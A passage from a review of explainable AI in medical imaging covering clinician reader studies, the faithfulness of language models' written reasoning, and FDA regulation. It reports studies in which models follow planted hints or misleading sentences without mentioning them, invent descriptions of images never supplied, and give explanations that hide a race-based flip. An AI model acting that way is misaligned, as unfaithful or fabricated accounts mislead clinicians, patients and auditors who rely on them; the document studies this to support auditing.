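To separate the two causes, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish cases from the old and new settings. They then gave more weight to the old cases that most resembled the new ones, either in the images or in how experts had outlined them. The network's accuracy on the reweighted cases estimates how accurate it would be if only that one factor had changed. The researchers then used Shapley values to divide the loss in accuracy between the two causes.

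In the experiment with new experts, the method attributed an average Dice loss of 7.4% to the outlining and 1.6% to the images. In the experiment with a new centre, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlining. The averages are in the expected directions, but the results varied widely, with a spread of 8.9 percentage points around the 7.4% and 9.1 around the 6.5%. The method could therefore easily mislead a hospital about its own case. Gordaliza and colleagues have also not yet tested it on simulated data in which they know the true contribution of each cause.

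The method requires expert outlines of lesions on scans from the new hospital and a correct list of what might have changed. If the new patients have smaller lesions but the analysis considers only differences in scanners and outlining, it may attribute the effect of lesion size to one of those. A hospital with enough outlined scans to use the method can already measure how much accuracy the model has lost. The method would add a rough estimate of whether to adjust the scanners or the rules for outlining lesions.

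## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes?

Automatically checking whether the area highlighted by a heatmap was inside the chest did little to help find a network's errors at a new hospital. A radiologist might do better, because they can see that the highlighted area is a chest drain and know that a drain is not a collapsed lung. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians diagnose stored cases with different kinds of help.

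### What a reader study has to contain

A reader study can show whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes only if the model is wrong about some of the cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but acknowledges that the participants saw only correct advice, so anyone who accepted all of it would have had a perfect score.

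The study also needs a comparison in which clinicians see the model's answer without the explanation. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with the answer and a heatmap. If they would have been right 79% of the time with the answer alone, the heatmap added one percentage point, but without that comparison it would appear to have added ten.

Researchers should report clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, because an explanation that makes clinicians agree with the model more often will improve their accuracy when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. They should also measure trust and decision time separately from accuracy, because either can change while accuracy stays the same.

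*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a further safeguard. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons listed for an insulin dose without telling the doctors. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real reasons probably wasn't what helped them.

### A biased model that showed its bias

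Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of a deliberately flawed model in JAMA in 2023. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Participants judged two cases without AI, then six with it, according to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six cases, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three.

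The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reported that their accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw the biased model's predictions. Those who also saw explanations were still 9.1 points below the accuracy without AI, so the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. With the standard model's predictions and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 points higher than without AI, but that gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves.

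The explanations contained the clue that clinicians needed, but mostly did not help them identify the model's incorrect reasoning. In one version, the biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and the image explanation highlighted body fat. Jenna Wiens, a co-author, said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that explanations could reduce the risk if they helped clinicians identify incorrect reasoning.

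Lack of preparation may be part of the reason. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, and the researchers suggested that training or written descriptions might work better than images. In Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, people clearly rejected a flawed classifier only after a warning about shortcuts, and only with one type of explanation. Jabbour's study therefore doesn't show that trained clinicians would miss the same clue, but many hospitals would be giving explanations to untrained clinicians.

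### How much comes from the answer?

Several studies allow a direct comparison between an answer alone and an answer with an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that names the features a dermatologist would look for and outlines them on the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version that showed only the explanation with the highest model confidence.

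Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, studied early diabetic eye disease. Their network scores small patches of the retina separately and averages the scores, and the software draws boxes around the patches that count most. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave radiologists heatmaps for lung lesions on chest films. The table adds a study of neurosurgeons from a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

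| Readers and task | No AI | Answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, melanoma | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 6 ophthalmologists, diabetic eye disease | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 113 radiologists, lung lesions | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |

(The melanoma and lung figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased cases and the accuracy on healthy ones.)

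In the first three rows, the model's answer raised accuracy by 5 to 15 points, and the explanation added another 0.8 to 2.8 points, between an eighth and a sixth of the total gain. In the first two studies, the gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

The last two rows show significant gains from explanations. The gain for the 76 dermatologists is less certain, because they all diagnosed the images with the model's answer alone before diagnosing the same images with explanations. Some of the 2.8-point gain may have come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors have a limited memory for medical images. This is a fair point, but randomising the order would have resolved the question.

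### The strongest positive result

Senoner's experiment does not have that problem, because the researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to see either the AI's score alone or the score with a heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment in defence of post hoc explanations. The radiologists were practising specialists, the heatmaps came from a real algorithm, and reading time did not increase. The gain was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

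The radiologists each read 50 films, seven of which showed a lesion. On its own, the AI found 71.4% of the lesions and had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. That means it correctly classified five of the seven films with a lesion and 40 of the 43 without one, and was wrong about the other five.

Radiologists who saw only the score agreed with 72.4% of the AI's correct outputs, or about 33 films, and overruled 57.7% of its wrong ones, or about three. Those who also saw heatmaps agreed with 82.1% of the correct outputs, or about 37 films, but overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones. The average radiologist with heatmaps therefore got about four more films right by accepting more correct outputs, but lost a third of a film by accepting more wrong ones. Both groups detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms on healthy films.

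This is a benefit, since false alarms lead to unnecessary CT scans. But the heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. It is unclear whether they made this harder, because Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, and five films are too few to settle it.

The overall effect of an explanation depends on how often the model is right. If $p$ is the share of cases the model gets right, $\Delta_r$ is the change in the clinicians' accuracy on those cases, and $\Delta_w$ is the change on the cases it gets wrong, then

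$$\text{total change} = p\,\Delta_r + (1-p)\,\Delta_w$$

In the lung experiment, $p$ is 0.9, $\Delta_r$ is +9.7 points and $\Delta_w$ is −6.9, so plain accuracy rises by about 8 points. The pneumothorax network that relies on chest drains finds 98% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without. If heatmaps had the same two effects there, they would mostly benefit patients with a drain, for whom the network already works well. Radiologists' accuracy would rise by about 9 points for those patients and change by 0.4 × 9.7 − 0.6 × 6.9, or about −0.3 points, for patients without a drain.

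The ophthalmologists' results follow the same pattern. Adding boxes to the model's answer significantly improved their accuracy when the model was right. Djoumessi and colleagues found no effect in either direction when it was wrong, though with six readers and 15 misclassified images per task, they could have detected only a large one. The boxes also cut the average time per image from 15.9 to 11.7 seconds, and readers sped up even on the images the model had misclassified. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the study.

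The boxes in the retina study come from the calculation that produces the score, so fidelity is much less of a worry than with a post hoc heatmap. Even so, the boxes did not lead these readers to the model's errors.

### When people do catch the errors

Explanations did help people catch errors in a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, but the participants were 48 workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Workers who saw heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only the score, a statistically significant difference.

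The likely reason is that the workers could check what the heatmap showed. They knew the products well, so if the heatmap marked a component that was present and correctly placed, they could tell that the AI was wrong. But a radiologist who looks at a highlighted smudge on a lung may see the same ambiguous shadow that caused the network's error. If the network has missed a lesion, the heatmap may not draw the radiologist's attention to it.

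In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists who used AI to stage cancer described a similar difference. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and so find local errors, but did not let them judge the logic of the staging. The explanation they trusted most followed clinical reasoning, but it also took more mental effort.

### Does the type of explanation matter?

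One experiment compared two explanation formats. In it, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Half the experimental conditions used local explanations, which put boxes around the important regions, and the other half used global explanations, which showed a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. Radiologists made both kinds by hand to imitate a good AI, so the experiment tested how explanations are presented rather than any particular method of generating them.

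| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference between the formats was not significant, and both groups did very badly. Because the researchers randomly chose which films came with wrong advice, the advice itself must have caused most of the drop. For a film with a right-sided pneumothorax, 97% of physicians gave the correct diagnosis when the AI did, but only 26% did so when it suggested pneumonia. They had all looked at the film before seeing the advice. (They could also accept the suggested text as it stood, which may have made agreement too easy.)

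Physicians adopted the AI's advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust" and warn that it could increase over-reliance, which means following AI advice without checking it enough. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared eight explanation formats in a survey of 33 participants, about five of whom were medical students. Participants liked a box combined with a written report best and rated it 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. Heatmaps scored 2.73, below the 3.24 for no explanation. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) also found weaknesses in heatmaps.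 Its model diagnosed a muscle disease accurately, but seven radiologists judged that the heatmaps lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

The survey's main result is that 50% trusted false diagnoses, but Wagner and Schlippe do not make clear whether this is half the people or half the judgements. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite format, 32% of diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. Each format came with only one wrong example, so differences between formats may be due to the X-rays used. The survey is better evidence that people can make bad decisions with explanations they like than that one format is safer than another.

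Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. In one study, 16 readers who saw similar past cases improved from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten readers who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the model. These are the only two studies in the review that explicitly tested safety and found a benefit. The idea is plausible because a reader who has to compare alternatives cannot simply accept a highlighted patch, but results from 26 readers are weak evidence on which to base a purchase.

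The format of written advice matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, while accuracy hardly changed. If a dermatologist has already diagnosed a melanoma because of its grey patterns, and the system then lists grey patterns as its reason, the dermatologist will feel surer, but the diagnosis and its accuracy will stay the same. Chanda and colleagues found that trust was slightly higher when the system's reasons overlapped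 more with the clinician's own.

Explanations can also make clinicians more confident in wrong answers, because the software explains those just as neatly. The melanoma clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's wrong answers without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase was not statistically significant, but the increase in their overall agreement with the system was. In a small study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

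Clinicians' own reports are therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In one assessment, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood several kinds of AI output. Clinicians can also underestimate how much an explanation helps. The 220 physicians were more accurate with boxes when the advice was correct, but did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful.

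Eye tracking records where people look, so it doesn't rely on self-reports. In the 2025 melanoma study, when explanations were on the screen, dermatologists' eyes stopped at an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed with the system and 16.7 when they agreed, so they were evidently paying attention to the conflict. But when the system was wrong, explanations did not significantly change how they looked at the images. Another eye-tracking study in Ud Din's review found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

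### The evidence as a whole

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, published up to November 2025. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect, and one had mixed results.

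The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on diagnosis, but this figure overstates the benefit of explanations because it includes the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the model's answer rather than the explanation. The studies are also often weak. Nearly two-thirds had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. They judged the studies too different to combine in a meta-analysis.

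The larger and more careful studies are mostly discouraging about heatmaps. In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though people had designed those heatmaps by hand. Another study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer images, and their accuracy fell. When 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts, they did not change their diagnoses. A trial in clinical use did find a significant improvement across three centres, so the setting matters. However, only four of the 51 studies took place in conditions close to normal practice.

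It is also unclear which clinicians benefit most from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations helped the most experienced users of dermoscopy (skin examination with a magnifying instrument) more than those who rarely performed it. The 2025 study measured experience in years and found no such relationship. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether they learn to use explanations better or stop reading them.

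### The same heatmap in an auditor's hands

The heatmap that highlighted body fat did not help most clinicians catch the model's mistakes, but it would be very useful to an auditor. An auditor who had the heatmaps of a thousand patients flagged for heart failure could notice that the highlighted area is often fat, then test whether the model relies on fat by comparing error rates for heavier and lighter patients or by editing the images.

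A clinician with one patient and two minutes can do none of this. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment spent about ten seconds on each film. An auditor who notices the highlighted fat can reject the model for its reasoning, but a clinician still has to decide whether this patient has heart failure. The model could still be right despite its bad reason, since overweight people do get heart failure, so the clinician has to go back to the patient's symptoms and tests.

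A developer who has used heatmaps to find a shortcut in a model has therefore not shown that clinicians will be safer with heatmaps on their screens. Showing that requires a reader study that includes the model's mistakes. If heatmaps don't make clinicians safer in such a study, a hospital has a reason to leave them off the radiologist's screen, but its auditors should still be able to see them.

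## Does a model's own written reasoning count as an explanation?

A language model can give its reasons in words, such as "There is a right-sided pneumothorax, because the edge of the lung is visible." Readers can easily mistake such a sentence for a record of how the model got its answer.

### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many models write out a long stretch of working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace as extra room to calculate, because what the model has written becomes input for what it writes next. This can make the answer more accurate.

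A model's written reasoning can influence its answer, but nothing ensures that it describes the model's computation. Training favours text that reads like sensible step-by-step reasoning. An explanation that lists the textbook signs of a pneumothorax would read as sensible even if the network had relied on a chest drain instead.

Clinicians often don't see the model's reasoning trace. Providers may hide it, or replace it with a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing". The clinician then reads only the response, which the model writes after the trace and which may give different reasons.

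### Adding a misleading hint

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested written reasoning by adding a clue that pointed to a wrong answer in a question. If the model switches to that answer, the clue caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the clue.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A hint this blunt is close to an instruction from the user, so the models may partly have been obeying it, but that would still be worth mentioning in the explanation.

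Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer. In another, it asserted that the wrong answer was correct. In a hospital, the misleading sentence might be an old diagnostic error that staff have copied from note to note. They tested two models with open reasoning traces, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, whose trace OpenAI withholds. For 1,153 of the questions, another language model checked whether the output mentioned the added sentence.

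| Model | Chose the wrong answer after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

Omitting the sentence matters only if it affected the answer. GPT-5.4's responses omitted the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those responses gave the asserted answer. That is about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions with no sign in the response of their source. With fabricated evidence, only 2% of the responses that omitted it gave the wrong answer, or about one per 100 questions.

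The traces mentioned the added sentence 81% to 98% of the time, much more often than the responses did, which makes them useful to an auditor. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small language model read each output and flag answers steered by something other than the clinical evidence. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. When given a description of the warning signs, it caught 78% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32% from any model's responses. They had written that description using the same data, so 78% is probably an overestimate. Without the description, it caught 46% from the traces and at most 18% from the responses.

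*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad partly supports this. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence added to the question. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and let the model finish. The first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the misleading sentence had contained fabricated evidence, but it took nearly three-quarters when the sentence had been a bare assertion.

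The planted sentence led to the answer through these traces, but someone reading them would not have learned that the sentence was responsible. This result comes from a few selected traces by one small model.

### Changing the patient or the reasoning

An auditor can also change a detail about the patient and compare the effect on the model's answer with the reasons the model gives. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a psychiatric exam question in which the patient arrives alert and oriented. Removing that detail was among the changes that most affected GPT-4o's answers, yet only about 10% of its explanations mentioned it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which hardly affected its answers. This is a single question, but it shows that an explanation can omit a detail that influenced the answer or cite one that hardly did.

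In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made such changes to four sets of medical questions. They altered the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding, or swapped words such as "acute" and "chronic". Across 11 open models, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer at least defensible in 98.5% of them, but the models' reasoning often described the wrong case. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, it wrote about acute mountain sickness.

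A model might take in a new detail without repeating the word, but when another language model judged the reasoning by its meaning, the figure was 74.3%. The reasoning mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. In about 17% of edits, the answer changed and the reasoning contained no hint of why. Some of those changes were probably noise, since harmless edits changed answers about as often. All 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could not calculate these rates for the three commercial models they tested because they had not saved the reasoning.

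A more direct test is to damage the reasoning and let the model continue from there, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Xu and colleagues cut the reasoning short, deleted steps and replaced key words. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. At the median, nine of the open models also did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning.

They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the final answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did drive the answer, and note that decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer. The models could always see the question, though, and may have solved it again. Multiple-choice exam questions may also need little reasoning, so the result may not hold for a complicated patient.

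Afolabi and colleagues left the reasoning alone and blacked out the passages of the question that it quoted as evidence. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is weak evidence that the reasons were false, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with silver hair, light skin, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. A model could use all four clues and still recognise the disease with one removed.

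They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, but the two rates they compare have very different denominators. ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and eight wrong, so its rate of helpful removals is based on eight questions. Its overall accuracy fell by two points when passages were missing.

### Describing an image that isn't there

For models that read images, the simplest test is to leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

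When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans, heart tracings and skin photographs that it had not been given, it invented diseases far more often than normal results, and melanoma and heart attacks were among the most common diagnoses. If an upload failed in a hospital, the clinician could receive a detailed description of a melanoma with nothing in the text to show that the model had never received the photograph.

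Four models also kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the researchers withheld the images. These figures exaggerate the problem, because guessing alone can preserve much of a model's accuracy. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. A small text-only model also beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark after training on the benchmark's questions, which mainly shows that the questions gave away the answers. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

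An auditor can test whether a model uses the image it is given by swapping in another patient's. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Some replacement films matched the original on the finding in question, and others had the opposite status. A model that reads films well should keep its answer after a matching swap and change it after an opposite one. The last column gives balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that require the film, where guessing would score 50%.

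| Model | Correct answers changed, matching film | Correct answers changed, opposite film | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the finding had changed. The other three used the film, but kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new film should have reversed them. Some of these errors may come from misreading the new film rather than ignoring it, since either would leave the answer unchanged.

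The researchers then blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the disease. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6% when they covered an area of the same size elsewhere. Some films had a second marked area that stayed visible, but on films with only one, covering it still changed only 37.6% of correct answers. If Gemma had justified each correct answer by pointing to the marked area, it would usually have cited evidence that the answer did not need.

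Training may be part of the cause. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that a model can do almost as well in training by ignoring the image, because its language part is already highly trained and can infer many answers from the question. At least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the paper's questions correctly without the image.

### Reading the model from the inside

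Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its internal values instead of its text. An image network turns each scan into a long list of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of patterns, using only a few for each scan. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to something a radiologist could name, such as a chest drain.

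Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to general-purpose medical image networks. The patterns the autoencoders found could rebuild the networks' internal values with an *R*² of up to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. In the best case, ten patterns kept 87.8% of the network's performance on later tasks. A language model then described what the patterns represented.

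These results show that a few patterns can hold much of the useful information, but not that a diagnostic model built on the network uses the pattern labelled "chest drain", or that the label is right. An auditor would have to check the label by looking at which films activate the pattern, and check whether the model uses the pattern by switching it off and seeing whether the pneumothorax score falls.

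### A good reason need not be the cause

Suppose the software reports a visible lung edge, and the radiologist sees it on the film. The lung edge is a good reason to diagnose a pneumothorax, even if the model produced its answer because of the drain. Philosophers would call the lung edge a normative reason, one that counts in favour of a decision, as opposed to a motivating reason, one that moved somebody to make it.

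Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people can trust a reliable model if its use can be justified, even when nobody can explain the model. They compare this to an appeal, where the judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not ask whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, really decided out of sympathy for the police. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) likewise concludes that being able to verify the output matters more than whether the reasoning is authentic.

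This is a good defence of written reasons for a single decision, but a poor one for an audit. If a judge always favoured the police, each opinion might look sound on its own, and the bias would show only across many cases. The network that relies on drains has the same problem. When it flags a treated patient, its written reason can accurately cite the lung edge. When it misses an untreated patient, it reports no pneumothorax, which leaves no written reason to check. An auditor who reviewed the reasons for every flagged film would therefore find nothing wrong.

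An auditor therefore needs to know what caused the model's output, and can find out by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Written reasoning is still useful for forming hypotheses to test, particularly if the vendor provides the full trace.

A clinician assessing a single patient mostly needs a justification they can check against the film, the record or a guideline. They have to actually check it, because the justification can be wrong. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed written explanations of heart tracings and found 23 of GPT-4o's 40 and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 completely incorrect. A reader could catch these errors, and newer models may make fewer of them.

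Lack and colleagues would discourage developers from showing users a model's reasons at all, because people tend to mistake fluent reasoning for understanding and defer to it. That seems too strict when the model cites a finding that the clinician can see on the film. The advice is sensible for claims such as "I concluded this because", which the clinician cannot check. Clinicians also need some causal facts, such as that the software misses untreated patients, but the auditor can establish these beforehand and put them in the instructions.

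Some designs make the justification part of the calculation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model turns the text into explicit statements, and a separate process does the reasoning, so staff can trace and correct each step. The language model can still misread a note, but staff can check the resulting statement against the record.

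Patients deciding whether to accept a treatment need a justification they can understand, but a patient who suspects a decision was unfair needs to know what caused it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations generally help people predict what the models will do, but it reports an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race from white to Black and marital status from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed, although the explanation had mentioned neither. If a model ranked patients for a scarce treatment in this way, a patient who lost out might receive an acceptable reason, and someone would have to rerun the model on an altered record to discover the bias.

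## What do regulators ask for, and what could they adopt?

Patients cannot rerun a hospital's model on an altered record, so whether anyone runs this test depends largely on what the law requires of developers and hospitals. Regulators mostly ask for information about the device, such as its intended use, accuracy and known weaknesses. They seldom ask for an explanation of a particular output, and they hardly ever ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

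### The model's logic, "when available"

In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on principles for telling people about medical devices that use machine learning. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines "logic" as information about how a model reached an output, and "explainability" as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way people understand. The regulators think developers should share the logic when it is available and easily understood, so a developer with an opaque network could follow all the principles without explaining any of its outputs. The principles are also voluntary.

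The principles are more demanding about the device itself. They call it good practice to disclose known failure modes, patient groups that are poorly represented in the data, and situations where the input will not resemble the development data. For the chest network that relies on drains, the sentence "misses many patients who have not yet been treated" would belong on that list and probably help a radiologist more than a heatmap. But the developer has to find this failure before disclosing it.

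The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They too are voluntary and focus on giving users clear information about the device.

The FDA went into more detail in January 2025 with draft guidance on what developers should submit when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device. The draft was issued as neither final nor for implementation (Federal Register, 2025). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year and that AI guidance was again among its priorities for 2027. The draft still appears not to be final. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, although developers who depart from it can expect questions.

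The American Medical Association urged the agency to finish the guidance because it would give physicians better labels and more information about how developers validated their devices, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Another group complained that the draft encourages monitoring after a device goes on sale but does not require it.

### The exemption for software a clinician can check

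In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA review. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. It must also support health professionals rather than patients, work from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or certain other signals.

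Software that analyses medical images fails the first condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out, so it cannot qualify for the exemption however well it explains its output. The FDA counts any image acquired for a medical purpose as a medical image, which would include a phone photograph of a mole taken to check for melanoma. A Brock calculator could plausibly qualify if a radiologist measures a lung nodule and types in its diameter, but a program that measured the nodule on the scan and applied the same equation could not.

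The line is reasonable because a clinician can check a recommendation based on a blood test against the test result and a guideline, but cannot repeat a calculation on 102,400 pixels.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions for software that doesn't read images. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends satisfying the last condition by stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Most of this information describes the device, not the reasons for one patient's result. The National Law Review reported that the FDA now also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. This is sensible because clinicians can't really review the basis for a result if they don't have time to check it.

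The exemption's weakness is that an explanation can take software out of FDA review without anyone testing whether the explanation is true. Suppose a developer relied on a language model's written reasons to meet the last condition. Linzmayer and Elhadad showed, using planted assertions, that such reasons can leave out what produced the answer, so a doctor could review them carefully and still miss it.

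### Examining software like a trainee doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy, so it creates no duties. In the paper, the agency asks the public 26 questions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, groups them under risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, the general-purpose models that devices are built on, and AI agents.

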